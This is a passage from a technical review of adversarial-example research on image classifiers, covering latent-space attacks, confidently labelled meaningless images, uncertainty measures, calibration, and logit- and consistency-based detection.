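The latent attack flipped nearly every correct prediction of the ordinary ImageNet classifier, while the attack on the squiggle classifier gained less than 4 points. The squiggle classifier was trained on far more data for a task with only two classes, so it probably had fewer errors to find. But the squiggle experiment also used an exact manifold and recomputed every label. Xiao and colleagues rely on the generator to preserve the class, and their table doesn't show how many predictions changed through encoding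 and decoding alone. Some of their "on-manifold" errors may therefore be flawed images or images that no longer show the original class. They also don't report the classifier's confidence before the attack.

Because a step in latent space can change a picture a great deal, they also tried an approximation that limits pixel changes directly. For each class, they ranked the directions in which the training pictures vary, from most to least variation, and allowed the attack to change a picture only along selected directions. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so there are 3,072 directions. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 12% under attacks along the top 500, to 22% along the bottom 500, and to about 5% when all directions were available. Small changes along the main directions of variation are therefore somewhat more harmful than equally small changes along those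 with the least variation, but either group alone caused most of the fall in accuracy.

### Consistent attacks on a linear classifier

In a linear model, one can write down exactly which changes preserve the correct label. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, assume that the true class of an input x depends on a score w\*·x, where w\* is a list of true weights. The classifier has learned its own weights, w. A change d within the attacker's budget is a consistent attack if it

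changes the classifier's prediction, and leaves the true score the same: w\*·(x + d) = w\*·x.

This is stricter than preserving the label, because the true score can change without crossing zero. The error rates are therefore lower bounds on how often a label-preserving attack can succeed.

The second condition means that d must be at right angles to w\*. The attacker can use only the part of the classifier's weights that is also at right angles to w\*, which I will write w⊥. When the budget limits straight-line length, the nearest consistent flip lies at a distance of

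m / ‖w⊥‖,

where m is the margin. Suppose that in the earlier two-pixel example the true class depends only on the second pixel. The attacker may then change only the first, so the nearest consistent flip is 1.15 away instead of 0.69, because the shorter change would also alter the true score. If the classifier had learned the true weights up to scale, w⊥ would be zero and no consistent attack could exist.

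A small misalignment matters more when the input has many dimensions. Suppose that inputs follow a normal distribution with a typical length of 1, and that w⊥ is a tenth as long as w. If the true rule has no randomness, this classifier is right about 97% of the time. By Vilucchio and colleagues' formula, a consistent attack of length 0.1 can flip 8% of its predictions if each input has 100 numbers, and 68% if each has 10,000. Tiny changes add up here as they do in the panda paper's argument, but a consistent attack is guaranteed not to change the correct label.

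Within one such classifier, higher confidence gives some protection. A 99.9% prediction has one and a half times the margin of a 99% prediction, so a consistent flip needs a change one and a half times as long. More training data also helps because it brings w closer to w\*, which weakens consistent attacks faster than unrestricted ones. Under the paper's assumptions, however, no finite amount of data per dimension completely removes the misalignment.

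The latent-variable model adds a simple generator. The true class now depends on d hidden numbers, z, while the classifier sees p features:

x = Fz + u

Here F is a fixed matrix that maps the latent vector z to features, and u is random noise. The attacker changes z without changing the true score w\*·z. Each change reaches the classifier only through F, so the attacker can't exploit weights on features that don't depend on z. Those weights still affect the margin because they multiply the noise in those features.

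Vilucchio and colleagues call the model overparameterised when p exceeds d, which gives the classifier more features than the label depends on. Whether the extra features help depends on which error is measured. The consistent robust error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong either before or after a consistent attack. The consistent boundary error is the share that it gets right before the attack and wrong after it, so it equals the consistent robust error minus the ordinary error rate.

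Over the range that the researchers plot, adding features lowers the consistent robust error but leaves the boundary error flat or slightly higher. The classifier makes fewer ordinary errors, but its correct answers are no harder to overturn. With extremely many features, both trends reverse. The boundary error falls because the learned weights lose their alignment with the true ones, so the classifier gets closer to guessing and has fewer correct answers that can be overturned. A small neural network trained on the same artificial data followed the same trends. The boundary error is the relevant measure of whether a correct and confident prediction can be overturned, and it should be read alongside ordinary accuracy.

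### Asking people to settle disagreements between classifiers

People can supply the correct class of a realistic picture, which no formula gives. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) made pictures on which two ImageNet classifiers sharply disagree and asked people which classifier was right. If one classifier labels a picture a lion and the other labels it a race car, they can't both be correct.

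The four classifiers were two convolutional networks and two transformers, all adversarially trained against pixel changes of up to 4/255. They labelled 71% to 80% of ordinary photographs correctly, and 42% to 62% under a strong pixel attack within that limit.

The pictures came from searching a generator, BigGAN, which makes a picture from 128 random numbers and a description of the class. For each picture, the researchers chose two of eight classes, such as "golden retriever" and "garbage truck", and let the search adjust the random numbers and the blend of the two classes. It minimised

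−ln(first classifier's probability for class A) − ln(second classifier's probability for class B).

The search used no gradients. It drew 22 candidates at a time, kept those that worked and continued for up to 500 rounds. Reznik and colleagues selected 1,008 pictures from 2,688 searches and some extra runs, favouring those for which each classifier gave its assigned class a high probability.

Sixty people took part, and ten judged each picture. They chose between the two classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Each classifier's answers matched people's 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to have it disagree with another classifier. The majority answer of the other participants matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

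This result follows partly from the design. The two classifiers always disagree, so a person's answer matches exactly one of them, and the four rates have to average 50%. The experiment could still have shown that one classifier matched people's answers while the others did not. In a simulation, a classifier whose probabilities matched human choices scored 85.5% to 87.9%. None of the four classifiers scored close to that, even on pictures where all ten people agreed.

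A classifier's agreement with people is more informative on pictures made without it, because the design doesn't fix the average there. Each of the four classifiers matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on pictures made to divide the other three. Seventeen other robust classifiers, none of them used to make the pictures, averaged 67.3%. Two people looking at the same picture agreed 81.3% of the time. Among the seventeen, classifiers that were more resistant to pixel attacks did not tend to agree with people more often.

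The participants could not answer "neither". Some pictures are easy to recognise, but others are ambiguous or hard to describe. Ten people may agree that a strange shape looks more like a truck than a dog without believing that it is a truck. Their votes are good evidence about which label fits better, but weaker evidence that either label is correct.

On a sample of the most divisive pictures, the classifiers gave their assigned class an average probability of 99%, counting only the two candidate classes. Confidence over all 1,000 classes may be lower, since a third class could have some of the probability. The search made every picture from scratch, so there was no starting confidence and no prediction flipped in the strict sense.

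Reznik and colleagues also tested whether a classifier's preference was stronger for pictures that people were more certain about, using a score from −1 to 1 that reflects both direction and strength. On the pictures made to target them, the two convolutional networks scored 0.10 and 0.15, and the transformers' scores were not clearly different from zero. Other people's answers scored at least 0.74 across the full set of pictures.

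## Meaningless images that receive confident labels

Some of the strange shapes that Reznik and colleagues generated may have belonged to neither of the two classes. No label would be correct for such an image, so an attacker has no correct prediction to flip. The classifier still has to return a label, so the best it can do is report low confidence. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, mapped the latent space of handwritten digits to see where a classifier does and doesn't report low confidence.

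### Two measures of doubt

Smith and Gal's classifier used dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units. Most programmers use dropout only during training, but Smith and Gal left it on afterwards, so the same picture got slightly different probabilities on each run. They then averaged the runs. This method takes little compute and approximates Bayesian inference, which averages the predictions of all possible networks, giving more weight to those that the training data support.

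The first measure of doubt is the predictive entropy,

H = −sum over classes of p × ln p,

where p is a class's average probability. It is 0 when the average is certain of one class and 2.30 when it spreads evenly over ten. The second measure is the mutual information,

I = H − average entropy of the individual runs,

which is high when each run is sure of its answer but the runs disagree.

With only two runs, if both give "1" and "7" 50% each, the entropy is 0.69 and the mutual information is 0, because the predictions are identical. If one run gives "1" 99% and the other gives "7" 99%, the average is still an even split with an entropy of 0.69, but each run's own entropy is only 0.06, so the mutual information is about 0.64. Confidence is 50% in both cases, so only the mutual information distinguishes an ambiguous digit from a picture that gets conflicting labels from different runs.

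An individual run's entropy can't be negative, so the mutual information can't exceed the predictive entropy. With ten classes and a confidence of 99%, the entropy is at most 0.078, and so is the mutual information. As Smith and Gal point out, an attack that raises the averaged confidence therefore also lowers the mutual information. The attacker doesn't need to target the mutual information or know that the defender is measuring it.

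### A map of the digit classifier's uncertainty

Smith and Gal trained a variational autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent space so that they could plot it. They decoded each point on the plot into an image, ran the classifier on the image and shaded the point by the classifier's uncertainty. The codes of the training digits form one cluster per class.

Between neighbouring clusters, the entropy is high and the mutual information is low. The pictures there look like digits but could belong to either class. A second test, which blended pairs of digits, gave the same result. The entropy rises whether the digits' latent codes or their pixels are blended. Blending the codes produces a plausible in-between digit and hardly changes the mutual information, whereas blending the pixels produces two overlapping digits, unlike anything in the training set, and the mutual information peaks midway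 through the blend.

This makes mutual information less promising as a way to detect latent-space attacks. Smith and Gal proposed it on the hypothesis that adversarial images lie off the data manifold, but latent-space attacks search for errors on or near it. An attack that stops at the boundary between two clusters would raise the entropy but not the mutual information, and one that continues until the new label has high confidence would raise neither.

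Far from all the clusters, the decoder's output stops resembling digits, so both measures should be high. But the map has holes there, regions where the decoder produces nonsense and the classifier labels it with high confidence. Smith and Gal show one such image, a meaningless shape that the network classified as a 2 "with high confidence". They don't report the confidence as a number or say how much of the map the holes cover. They attribute the holes to dropout sampling only networks close to a single solution. These networks are so similar that they make the same baseless prediction, so their agreement isn't evidence that the prediction is right.

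Confident answers far from the data also have a general explanation. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network is linear within each of a finite number of regions. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters a region that it never leaves. In almost every direction, the logits then grow at different rates, so the margin grows without limit and the confidence approaches 100%.

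Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. It doesn't fully explain the holes either, since even a very distant code should decode to pixel values within or close to that range. Bayesian averaging reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that an approximate version keeps confidence on distant inputs under a limit below 100%. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) notes that this limit can still be far above an even split between classes.

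### A grid search for confident nonsense

Gal and Smith (2018) turned the holes into an attack in their follow-up paper, *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*. The attacker encodes a set of digits as points in a two-dimensional latent space and lays a grid over it. The attacker then decodes each grid point into an image, measures the classifier's confidence on it, and keeps the high-confidence points that lie farthest from any training digit. The search needs only the classifier's reported confidence, not its gradients.

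An attack succeeded if it produced a meaningless image that received a probability above 90%. The grid search succeeded 76% of the time, and the one-step gradient attack from the panda paper 60%. Gal and Smith warn that they generated only 15 images. (The 76% can't be an exact share of 15, since 11 successes would be 73% and 12 would be 80%.) A gap of two or three images doesn't show which attack is better, but both success rates show that meaningless images with confident labels are easy to find in this latent space.

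They then compared dropout with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a very slow method that comes close to exact Bayesian inference on small networks. The HMC map had no such holes. At some grid points where the mutual information was zero under dropout, it was clearly above zero under HMC. This suggests that dropout's crude averaging causes the holes, rather than anything about the digits.

HMC also did well on an artificial set of 0s, 1s and 4s, for which Gal and Smith could compute each picture's probability. The mutual information tended to be higher for less probable pictures.

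Gal and Smith's theorem states that an idealised Bayesian classifier has no adversarial examples, which here include meaningless images that receive confident labels. Close to each training picture, the classifier's output can't change abruptly, so the prediction stays confident and correct. Everywhere else, the classifier's definition requires the mutual information to exceed the entropy of a prediction made with, say, 90% confidence. The predictive entropy is never smaller than the mutual information, so confidence can't reach 90% there. The argument is valid, but most of its conclusion is already contained in the definition. Gal and Smith state that they have not proved that such a classifier exists.

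### What ensembles repair

If one dropout network explores only one solution, several networks trained from different random starting weights should explore several. Because they were all trained on digits, they should label digits the same way, but nothing in that training should make them all label the same meaningless shape a 2. Smith and Gal pooled the runs of a small ensemble of such networks, and some of the holes disappeared from the map. In the follow-up, the ensemble's mutual information was also closer to HMC's. An ensemble of networks without dropout left more holes than the dropout ensemble.

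It is hard to say how much the ensemble helps, because the evidence about the holes consists of plots. Gal and Smith don't count the holes before and after, and they don't report running the grid search against the ensemble. Their numerical results come from a pixel attack on ordinary digits. The attack's success rate fell from 37% to 26% for small changes and from 91% to 79% for larger ones when they used four dropout networks instead of one. The ensemble could also miss solutions, since training from different starting weights may not find all of them.

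Gal and Smith object to adding an eleventh class for "not a digit" because it would need examples of everything that isn't a digit, and no finite training set contains them all. Hein and colleagues instead trained the classifier to give equal probability to every class on random noise. The classifier still made confident predictions on images close to the noise, so they also searched around each noise image for the variant it classified most confidently and trained on that. This considerably reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same. They didn't test the method on meaningless images found by searching a latent space, which needn't look like noise.

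### Empty regions that contain real digits

A code far from the training data doesn't always decode to nonsense. *Into the Void* (Zhang, Estro et al., 2025) presents a general method for finding gaps in data and tests it on handwritten digits, among other things. An autoencoder compressed each digit to four numbers, and a separate classifier classified digits with 99.17% accuracy.

The search uses a formula for the forces between molecules. A point starts at a random place in the latent space, and each of its nearest data points pushes it away if it is closer than 1.12σ and pulls it back if it is farther, where σ is a typical spacing. The point moves in small steps until the forces nearly cancel, which tends to leave it in the middle of a gap between data points. The decoder then turns the point into a picture. In the digit experiment, the classifier did not guide the search.

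Zhang and colleagues report "numerous meaningful empty-space images" that the classifier got wrong. One was a 7 that it labelled "5". They made another by adjusting the code of a 7 by hand until a faint extra line turned it into a 9, but the classifier still labelled it "7". This is the reverse of a flip, where the prediction changes for an image whose correct class stays the same.

These pictures have correct labels, so the classifier's mistakes on them are ordinary errors, and it should have given the right label rather than lowered its confidence. The paper doesn't report how many such errors there were or how confident the classifier was, so it doesn't show whether the classifier errs more often in the gaps than on test digits, where it is wrong 0.83% of the time. It also doesn't mention having anyone else label the pictures. Still, a detector that rejected every code far from the training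 data would reject some readable digits along with the meaningless images.

### From digits to larger models

Smith and Gal knew that many defences work on handwritten digits but fail elsewhere, so they also tested their measures on photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet-50 network pretrained on ImageNet and retrained its last layers with dropout. The inputs were ordinary photographs, photographs with random noise, and photographs altered by pixel attacks. All of these have a correct class, so the experiment tests whether mutual information can detect attacks but doesn't test it on meaningless images.

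Each measure's score is the chance that an attacked photograph gets a higher value than an unattacked one, so guessing would score 0.5. Mutual information scored 0.73 and entropy only 0.07 against the basic iterative method attack at its smaller size. Entropy's low score means the classifier was usually more confident about attacked photographs than about unattacked ones.

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, found several errors in the code for the mutual information experiment. With the errors corrected, detection was no better than chance. One error clipped the noisy photographs so severely that nearly every pixel became 0 or 1. The photographs then looked much alike and had very low mutual information, which made them easy to tell from the attacked ones. Another error weakened the attacks. Gal and Smith had reported that an ensemble of five networks raised the score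 from 0.63 to 0.77 on the same kind of photographs, but they followed the same experimental set-up, so that improvement is also in doubt.

Feng and colleagues also ran a test with inputs that have no correct class. They gave a digit classifier equal numbers of digit and clothing images, and let it refuse the images it was least certain about. They averaged its accuracy on the remaining images over all refusal rates. On this scale, random refusals score 50%, the best possible score is 87.5% and the worst is 12.5%. An attacker changed the pixels of the clothing images to make the classifier more certain about them.

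| Method | Clothes unaltered | Clothes attacked |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 83.9% | 47.2% |
| Dropout | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| Two other Bayesian approximations | 83.9% and 84.1% | 18.0% and 15.5% |

Without an attacker, all four methods rejected the clothing images almost perfectly. Under attack, the three approximations mostly rejected the digits and accepted the clothing. HMC did better, but still slightly worse than chance. This is consistent with Gal and Smith's hole-free map, which covers a two-dimensional surface, while the pixel attacker can change all 784 pixels of a digit image, each by up to 30% of the brightness range.

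Larger networks may also weaken the disagreement that mutual information depends on. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) trained 24 copies of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, sorted them into groups and averaged the predictions within each group. The larger the groups, the less their averages disagreed about pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. This is expected, because averages of many networks all approach the same value. Kirsch suggests that a wide network does similar averaging internally. Consistent with this, mutual information fell as digit classifiers got wider, although their accuracy stayed the same.

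The alarm may still be useful, because the wider digit classifiers were slightly better at separating digits from clothes, even though the gap between the two had shrunk. But someone who set an alarm threshold on a small network and kept it for a large one could miss most of the foreign pictures.

The latent space of a large model is too large to map. A grid with 100 values per coordinate has 10,000 points in two dimensions and 100 million in four. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) searched a space of 3,136 dimensions, the latent codes of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. They were looking for one picture that fitted 25 ImageNet class names at once according to CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. Their evolutionary search started from a random code and tried 28 candidates in each of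 50,000 rounds, using only CLIP's scores and always trying to raise the lowest of the 25.

The resulting picture scored higher for the targeted class names than 97.92% of the real photographs of those classes scored for their own. It also beat 74% of the photographs in the 975 untargeted classes. Pixel searches with access to CLIP's gradients did slightly better, beating over 99% of the photographs in the targeted classes. Freiberger and colleagues describe pictures of this kind as unrecognisable or unrelated to the captions.

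These scores measure similarity and are not class probabilities. If a classifier used softmax to choose among the 25 names, nearly equal scores could give each name a low probability, which would be the right response to a meaningless picture. An image search engine instead ranks pictures separately for each caption, so the same picture could rank first for all 25.

Freiberger and colleagues found that moving CLIP's picture codes and caption codes closer together weakened the attack. The picture from the latent search then outscored only 1.28% of the photographs, but a new search against the adjusted model produced a picture that outscored 38.64%.

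## What confidence can tell someone who relies on it

People rely on a classifier's confidence in at least three ways. They take high confidence in an ordinary prediction as a sign that it would be hard to overturn. When a picture may already be the product of an attack, they take high confidence as a sign that its label is right. They also treat low confidence as a warning, and either reject the picture or pass it to a person. An attacker interferes with each use differently, so each needs its own evidence.

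### Confidence, steepness and the no-flip bound

A two-class prediction with 99.99% confidence has a margin of 9.21. Dividing both logits by 2 halves the margin to 4.61 and lowers the confidence to 99%. The decision boundary doesn't move, just as it didn't when the linear classifier's weights were doubled, so a 99% prediction can be exactly as hard to overturn as a 99.99% one. Engineers rescale logits this way in temperature scaling, dividing them all by a constant, the temperature, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on pictures kept out of training.

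Confidence leaves out how fast the logits can change. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, give a condition that includes it, which they describe as already familiar:

no flip is possible if m > √2 × L × ε.

Here m is the margin and ε is the greatest straight-line distance the attacker can move the picture. L is a Lipschitz constant, which means that the logits, treated as one list of numbers, move at most L times as far as the picture does.

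The √2 comes from splitting the change equally between two logits. To flip the prediction, the leading logit's fall and a rival's rise must add up to at least m. If the list of logits moves a distance D, the gap between the two closes most when each shifts by D/√2, which closes a gap of √2 × D. The limit on how far the picture moves keeps D to at most L × ε.

With L = 10 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is 7.07. A two-class prediction at 99.9% has a margin of 6.91 and fails the test, while one at 99.99% has a margin of 9.21 and passes. Failing only means that the bound can't rule out a flip. Halving the logits also halves L, so the threshold drops to 3.54. The 99.99% prediction now has a confidence of 99% and still passes, although 99.9% was not enough before.

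For a latent search, the generator determines how far the picture can move. Let L_G be the generator's own Lipschitz constant, so that moving the code by r moves the decoded picture by at most L_G × r. Then

no flip is possible if m > √2 × L × L_G × r.

If L_G is 2, a latent step of 0.25 moves the picture by at most 0.5, so the threshold is again 7.07. This threshold applies to the margin of the decoded picture G(z), not of the original photograph. The bound can also be far too conservative, because it assumes that the generator moves pictures fastest in the direction to which the classifier is most sensitive. The generator that varied two pixels only along (8, −6), for example, could not change the margin at all.

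The bound guarantees that the label stays the same within a certain latent distance, but that label can still be wrong. If a latent step of length r can turn a 3 into a clear 8, a classifier whose label cannot change within that distance must misclassify one of them.

It is difficult to find an L small enough to be useful for a deep network, so Kalita and Singh use measurements instead. They apply six mild changes to 1,000 unlabelled pictures: a two-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. For each picture they record the largest change in the logits, multiply it by √2, and set the threshold at a high percentile of the results. A new picture passes if its margin exceeds the threshold.

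With the threshold at roughly the 95th percentile, 23.2% of new pictures passed. Only 0.02% of all pictures both passed and had their predictions flipped, below the guaranteed limit of 5%. The share that passed ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. The guarantee holds only if changes to new pictures move the logits about as much as changes to the measured ones did, so it covers mild accidental changes but not the worse ones an attacker looks for.

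### Similar confidence, different robustness

Within one classifier, a larger margin may still mean a greater distance to the boundary. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) calls a classifier margin-consistent if ranking pictures by margin gives the same order as ranking them by the smallest change that flips their predicted class. It measures how well the two rankings agree with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders match and −1 when one reverses the other. Someone who wants to use confidence as a sign of robustness could first run this check on their own classifier.

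In *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) directly compared confidence with distance to a flip point, an input at which two classes tie for the highest score. They searched for the flip point closest to each input. They first condensed each handwritten digit into 100 numbers and measured distances between these sets of numbers.

Two networks, each trained on half of the digits, together made about 1,450 mistakes on the halves they had not seen. More than 73% of the mistakes had a confidence of at least 80%, yet almost all of them lay close to a flip point. One network read an 8 as a 3 with 98% confidence. That digit was 0.16 from the boundary with "8" and at least 0.56 from every other boundary. Whenever a misread digit lay close to a flip point, the class across the nearest boundary was the correct one.

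The result was similar for measurements of breast tumours. The average distance was 0.022 for mistakes and 0.103 for correct answers, although average confidence was above 99% for both. However, the average for mistakes comes from only about six cases, because the network classified 94.7% of roughly 114 test cases correctly.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary go too far in concluding that a high softmax score is no indication of reliability. They don't report how many correct answers had a confidence above 80%, so there is no baseline for the 73%. Kalita and Singh found that a random correct prediction had higher confidence than a random wrong one 87.6% of the time, averaged over 16 combinations of network and data set, where guessing would give 50%. Even among predictions above 90% confidence, the correct one had the larger margin 77.3% of the time.

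*MiniFool* (Flek, Janik and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing predictions with the same starting confidence. The researchers studied jets, the sprays of particles from collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. The network DeepJet uses more than 600 measurements of a jet to estimate the probability that a bottom quark produced it. The jets were simulated, so the researchers knew what had produced each one. They randomly drew 200 jets that DeepJet had attributed to a bottom quark with at least 87% confidence, 100 classified correctly and 100 incorrectly.

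Their attack minimises

average of (change in a measurement / (s × its uncertainty))² + (score for the original class)²

The first term penalizes changes heavily when they are large compared with the measurement's uncertainty. Raising s reduces the penalty on every change, so the value of s at which the score collapses shows how strong an attack the prediction can withstand. For the jets, the uncertainties were too hard to estimate, so the researchers set them all to 1. Their values of s are therefore useful only for comparing jets with one another.

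The wrong predictions flipped at lower values of s than the correct ones. The confident jets as a group were also harder to flip than the full data set, so starting confidence offered some protection. The paper plots averages and their spread but doesn't report how many of the wrong jets a cut-off on s would have caught. Because 87% was only the minimum score, the correct jets may also have started with somewhat higher scores than the wrong ones. Pairing correct and wrong jets with equal scores would show whether this explains the difference in s.

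Flek and colleagues also tried the method on real data, where the correct answers are unknown. IceCube, a neutrino detector buried in Antarctic ice, had reported seven candidate tau neutrinos, of which about 0.5 were expected to be false. With realistic uncertainties, the attack overturned one of the seven. Overturning the other six required uncertainties about ten times larger, which the experiment rules out. In simulations, false candidates tended to behave like the overturned one and genuine candidates like the other six. The classifier's confidence in one simulated false candidate fell from 99.1% to 14.1% after changes compatible with the measurement errors.

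Among predictions above 90% confidence, the share of Kalita and Singh's six mild changes that left the label the same separated right from wrong answers 50.8% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Probably too few confident predictions flip under a slight blur or rotation for this share to be useful. MiniFool and the flip-point search look for the smallest change that flips each prediction, so they can still rank predictions that none of the mild changes flip.

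A confident prediction is not safe from an attacker who has access to the model's gradients. When Kalita and Singh ran projected gradient descent on four ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the attack succeeded 98% of the time with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 100% of the time with 8/255, including on the most confident predictions.

### Why calibration gives no assurance against an attacker

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 100 of every 10,000 ordinary predictions made with 99% confidence should be wrong. That 1% error rate is an average over ordinary pictures, and it doesn't apply to pictures an attacker chooses. If an attacker adds ten pictures, each found by a search and wrongly labelled with 99% confidence, the errors rise from about 100 to about 110. Chance commonly moves the total by about 10 in either direction, so the classifier still looks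 calibrated even though all ten attacks succeeded.

Calibration can also fail without an attacker. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. In Kalita and Singh's study, it was 0.009, or about one percentage point, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.115 for another on retinal scans. In the retinal training data, 47% of the scans were normal and 8% showed drusen, a kind of deposit under the retina, while the test set had equal numbers of all four classes. The network recognised only 12% of the drusen scans. The difference in class mix between the training and test data probably explains part of the poor calibration, and an attacker can change the mix much more drastically.

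When a classifier is under attack, high confidence can even be a sign that a picture has been altered. Kalita and Singh attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks and compared random pairs of attacked and unaltered pictures. The attacked picture had the higher confidence in 63% of pairs with a budget of 2/255, about 90% with 4/255 and about 98% with 8/255, because the attack continues after the label has changed. A defender can't simply reject the highest scores, because the attacker could stop earlier and some genuine pictures score as high as attacked ones, as happened with LatentPoison's altered smiles.

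Temperature scaling doesn't help here because it lowers the classifier's confidence on attacked and ordinary pictures by the same formula and leaves every wrong label unchanged. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) similarly reports that one method of getting language models to state their confidence in words was much better calibrated than others, but also more vulnerable to attack.

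### Low confidence as an alarm

An alarm that goes off at low confidence should catch attacks that stop at the first wrong label, where the two leading classes are nearly tied. An attacker who knows about the alarm can keep going. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting for this, κ, in the part of its loss that deals with the label:

the larger of (highest logit of any other class − logit of the wrong class) and −κ

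This keeps falling until the wrong class leads by κ. With two classes, a κ of 9.2 gives an ending confidence of 99.99%.

The extra confidence usually requires a larger change. In the two-pixel linear classifier, reaching a margin of 6.9 in favour of the other class takes a change of 1.38, twice the 0.69 needed just to flip the prediction. The alarm may therefore stop an attacker who can change the pixels only slightly, but a latent-space attacker often has no such limit.

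In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) attacked their network, which rates how visible a test object is in a CT scan. The attack's success rate barely changed until κ reached about 0.5, then dropped sharply. It dropped because the network produces a single score between 0 and 1, which the researchers convert into four stand-ins for logits, and the attack could not push these far enough apart to satisfy a larger κ. Ordinary logits have no such limit, so defenders of most classifiers can conclude little from this result.

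A correct label can also come with low confidence. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes an attack that lowers a classifier's confidence while leaving its prediction correct. After a change of at most 0.03 per pixel value, a classifier still labelled a picture of a Samoyed dog correctly, but with 2.3% confidence. If every uncertain picture goes to human reviewers, such an attack could overwhelm them with correct predictions.

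### Looking at the logits instead

Once a confidence score rounds to 1, it no longer shows how far an attack has gone. For two classes, a program computes confidence as 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin between the two classes' raw scores. Most networks use single-precision numbers, which have 24 binary digits of precision. When e^(−m) is smaller than 2^(−24), or about 0.00000006, adding it to 1 gives exactly 1. The margin reaches this point at 24 × ln 2, or about 16.6, so every margin above about 17 gives the same confidence. If 999 other classes share the remaining probability equally, the margin has to reach about 23.5 before this happens.

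Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) show in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* that very different logits can produce the same printed confidence of 1. They made three attacked versions of a photograph that ResNet-50 had labelled "arctic fox" with 99% confidence. The network labelled all three "radio" with a confidence of 1, but the logits for "radio" were about 100, 500 and 4,000. Among the unaltered photographs in the ImageNet validation set, the highest logit for any class was about 52, and the highest for "radio" was about 23.

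Confidence can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Ozbulak and colleagues raised the logits of two wrong classes together, which kept the confidence near 60%. As the attack continued, its images became more likely to fool a second network, but the confidence hardly changed. An alarm that flags confidence below 90% would catch such an image, but confidence alone would not distinguish it from an ambiguous photograph.

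In a follow-up, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, turned the observation into a defence. For each class, they take the logits of correctly classified training pictures and reject any new picture whose logit exceeds

Q₃ + k × (Q₃ − Q₁)

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the 25th and 75th percentiles. With k at 3, this rejected at most 0.07% of genuine pictures on the data sets they tried. A slightly higher k, between 3.9 and 4.9 for most of the networks, rejected none.

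The paper's estimates of how many attacks a logit threshold detects run from 26% for handwritten digits to 89% for one ImageNet network. These percentages are shares of a range of logits, not shares of attacks. The researchers subtract the threshold from the highest logit that an attack reached, then divide by that highest logit. If an attack can reach 4,000 and the threshold is 52, the formula gives almost 99%, even if every actual attacker stops at 30 and goes undetected.

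Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can easily stop early. An attacker who knows the threshold can limit the logit and still end with very high confidence. If "radio" has a logit of 23, within the genuine range, and the runner-up has 10, the confidence is about 99.9998%. Ozbulak and colleagues recommend the threshold only as a first check that takes little computation, and it seems reasonable for that purpose.

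### Checking whether the label survives small changes

A defender can also alter each incoming picture slightly and see whether the classifier changes its answer. Kalita and Singh make six mild changes to each picture and compute a consistency score from the share that leave the label the same and the average change in confidence. On ordinary pictures, this score separated right answers from wrong ones less well than plain confidence did (81.9% of pairs against 87.6%), and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

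The no-flip bound explains why rerunning the classifier on mildly changed copies of a picture adds little information beyond the margin. A mild change can flip the label only if it moves the logits far enough compared with the margin. The original picture already gives the margin, so the extra runs help only if the logits move further for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same margin. They hardly did, and at equal margins the amount of movement separated right from wrong predictions only 51.5% of the time.

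When an attack raises the margin of a wrong label, the original output becomes misleading and the extra runs become useful. Against an attacker unaware of the check, the consistency score distinguished attacked pictures from unaltered ones in 83% of pairs with an attack budget of 2/255, 80% with 4/255 and 73% with 8/255. Confidence distinguished them in only 37%, 10.5% and 2.3% of pairs.

Kalita and Singh then gave the attacker knowledge of the defence. The new attack looks for a wrong label that also stays the same under the six changes, and a weight sets how much this stability counts. The last column of the table gives the share of pairs in which the score picked out the attacked picture.

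| Pixel budget | Weight on stability | Attack success rate | Attacked picture detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 81% |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 67% |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 9% |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 76% |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 67% |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 5% |

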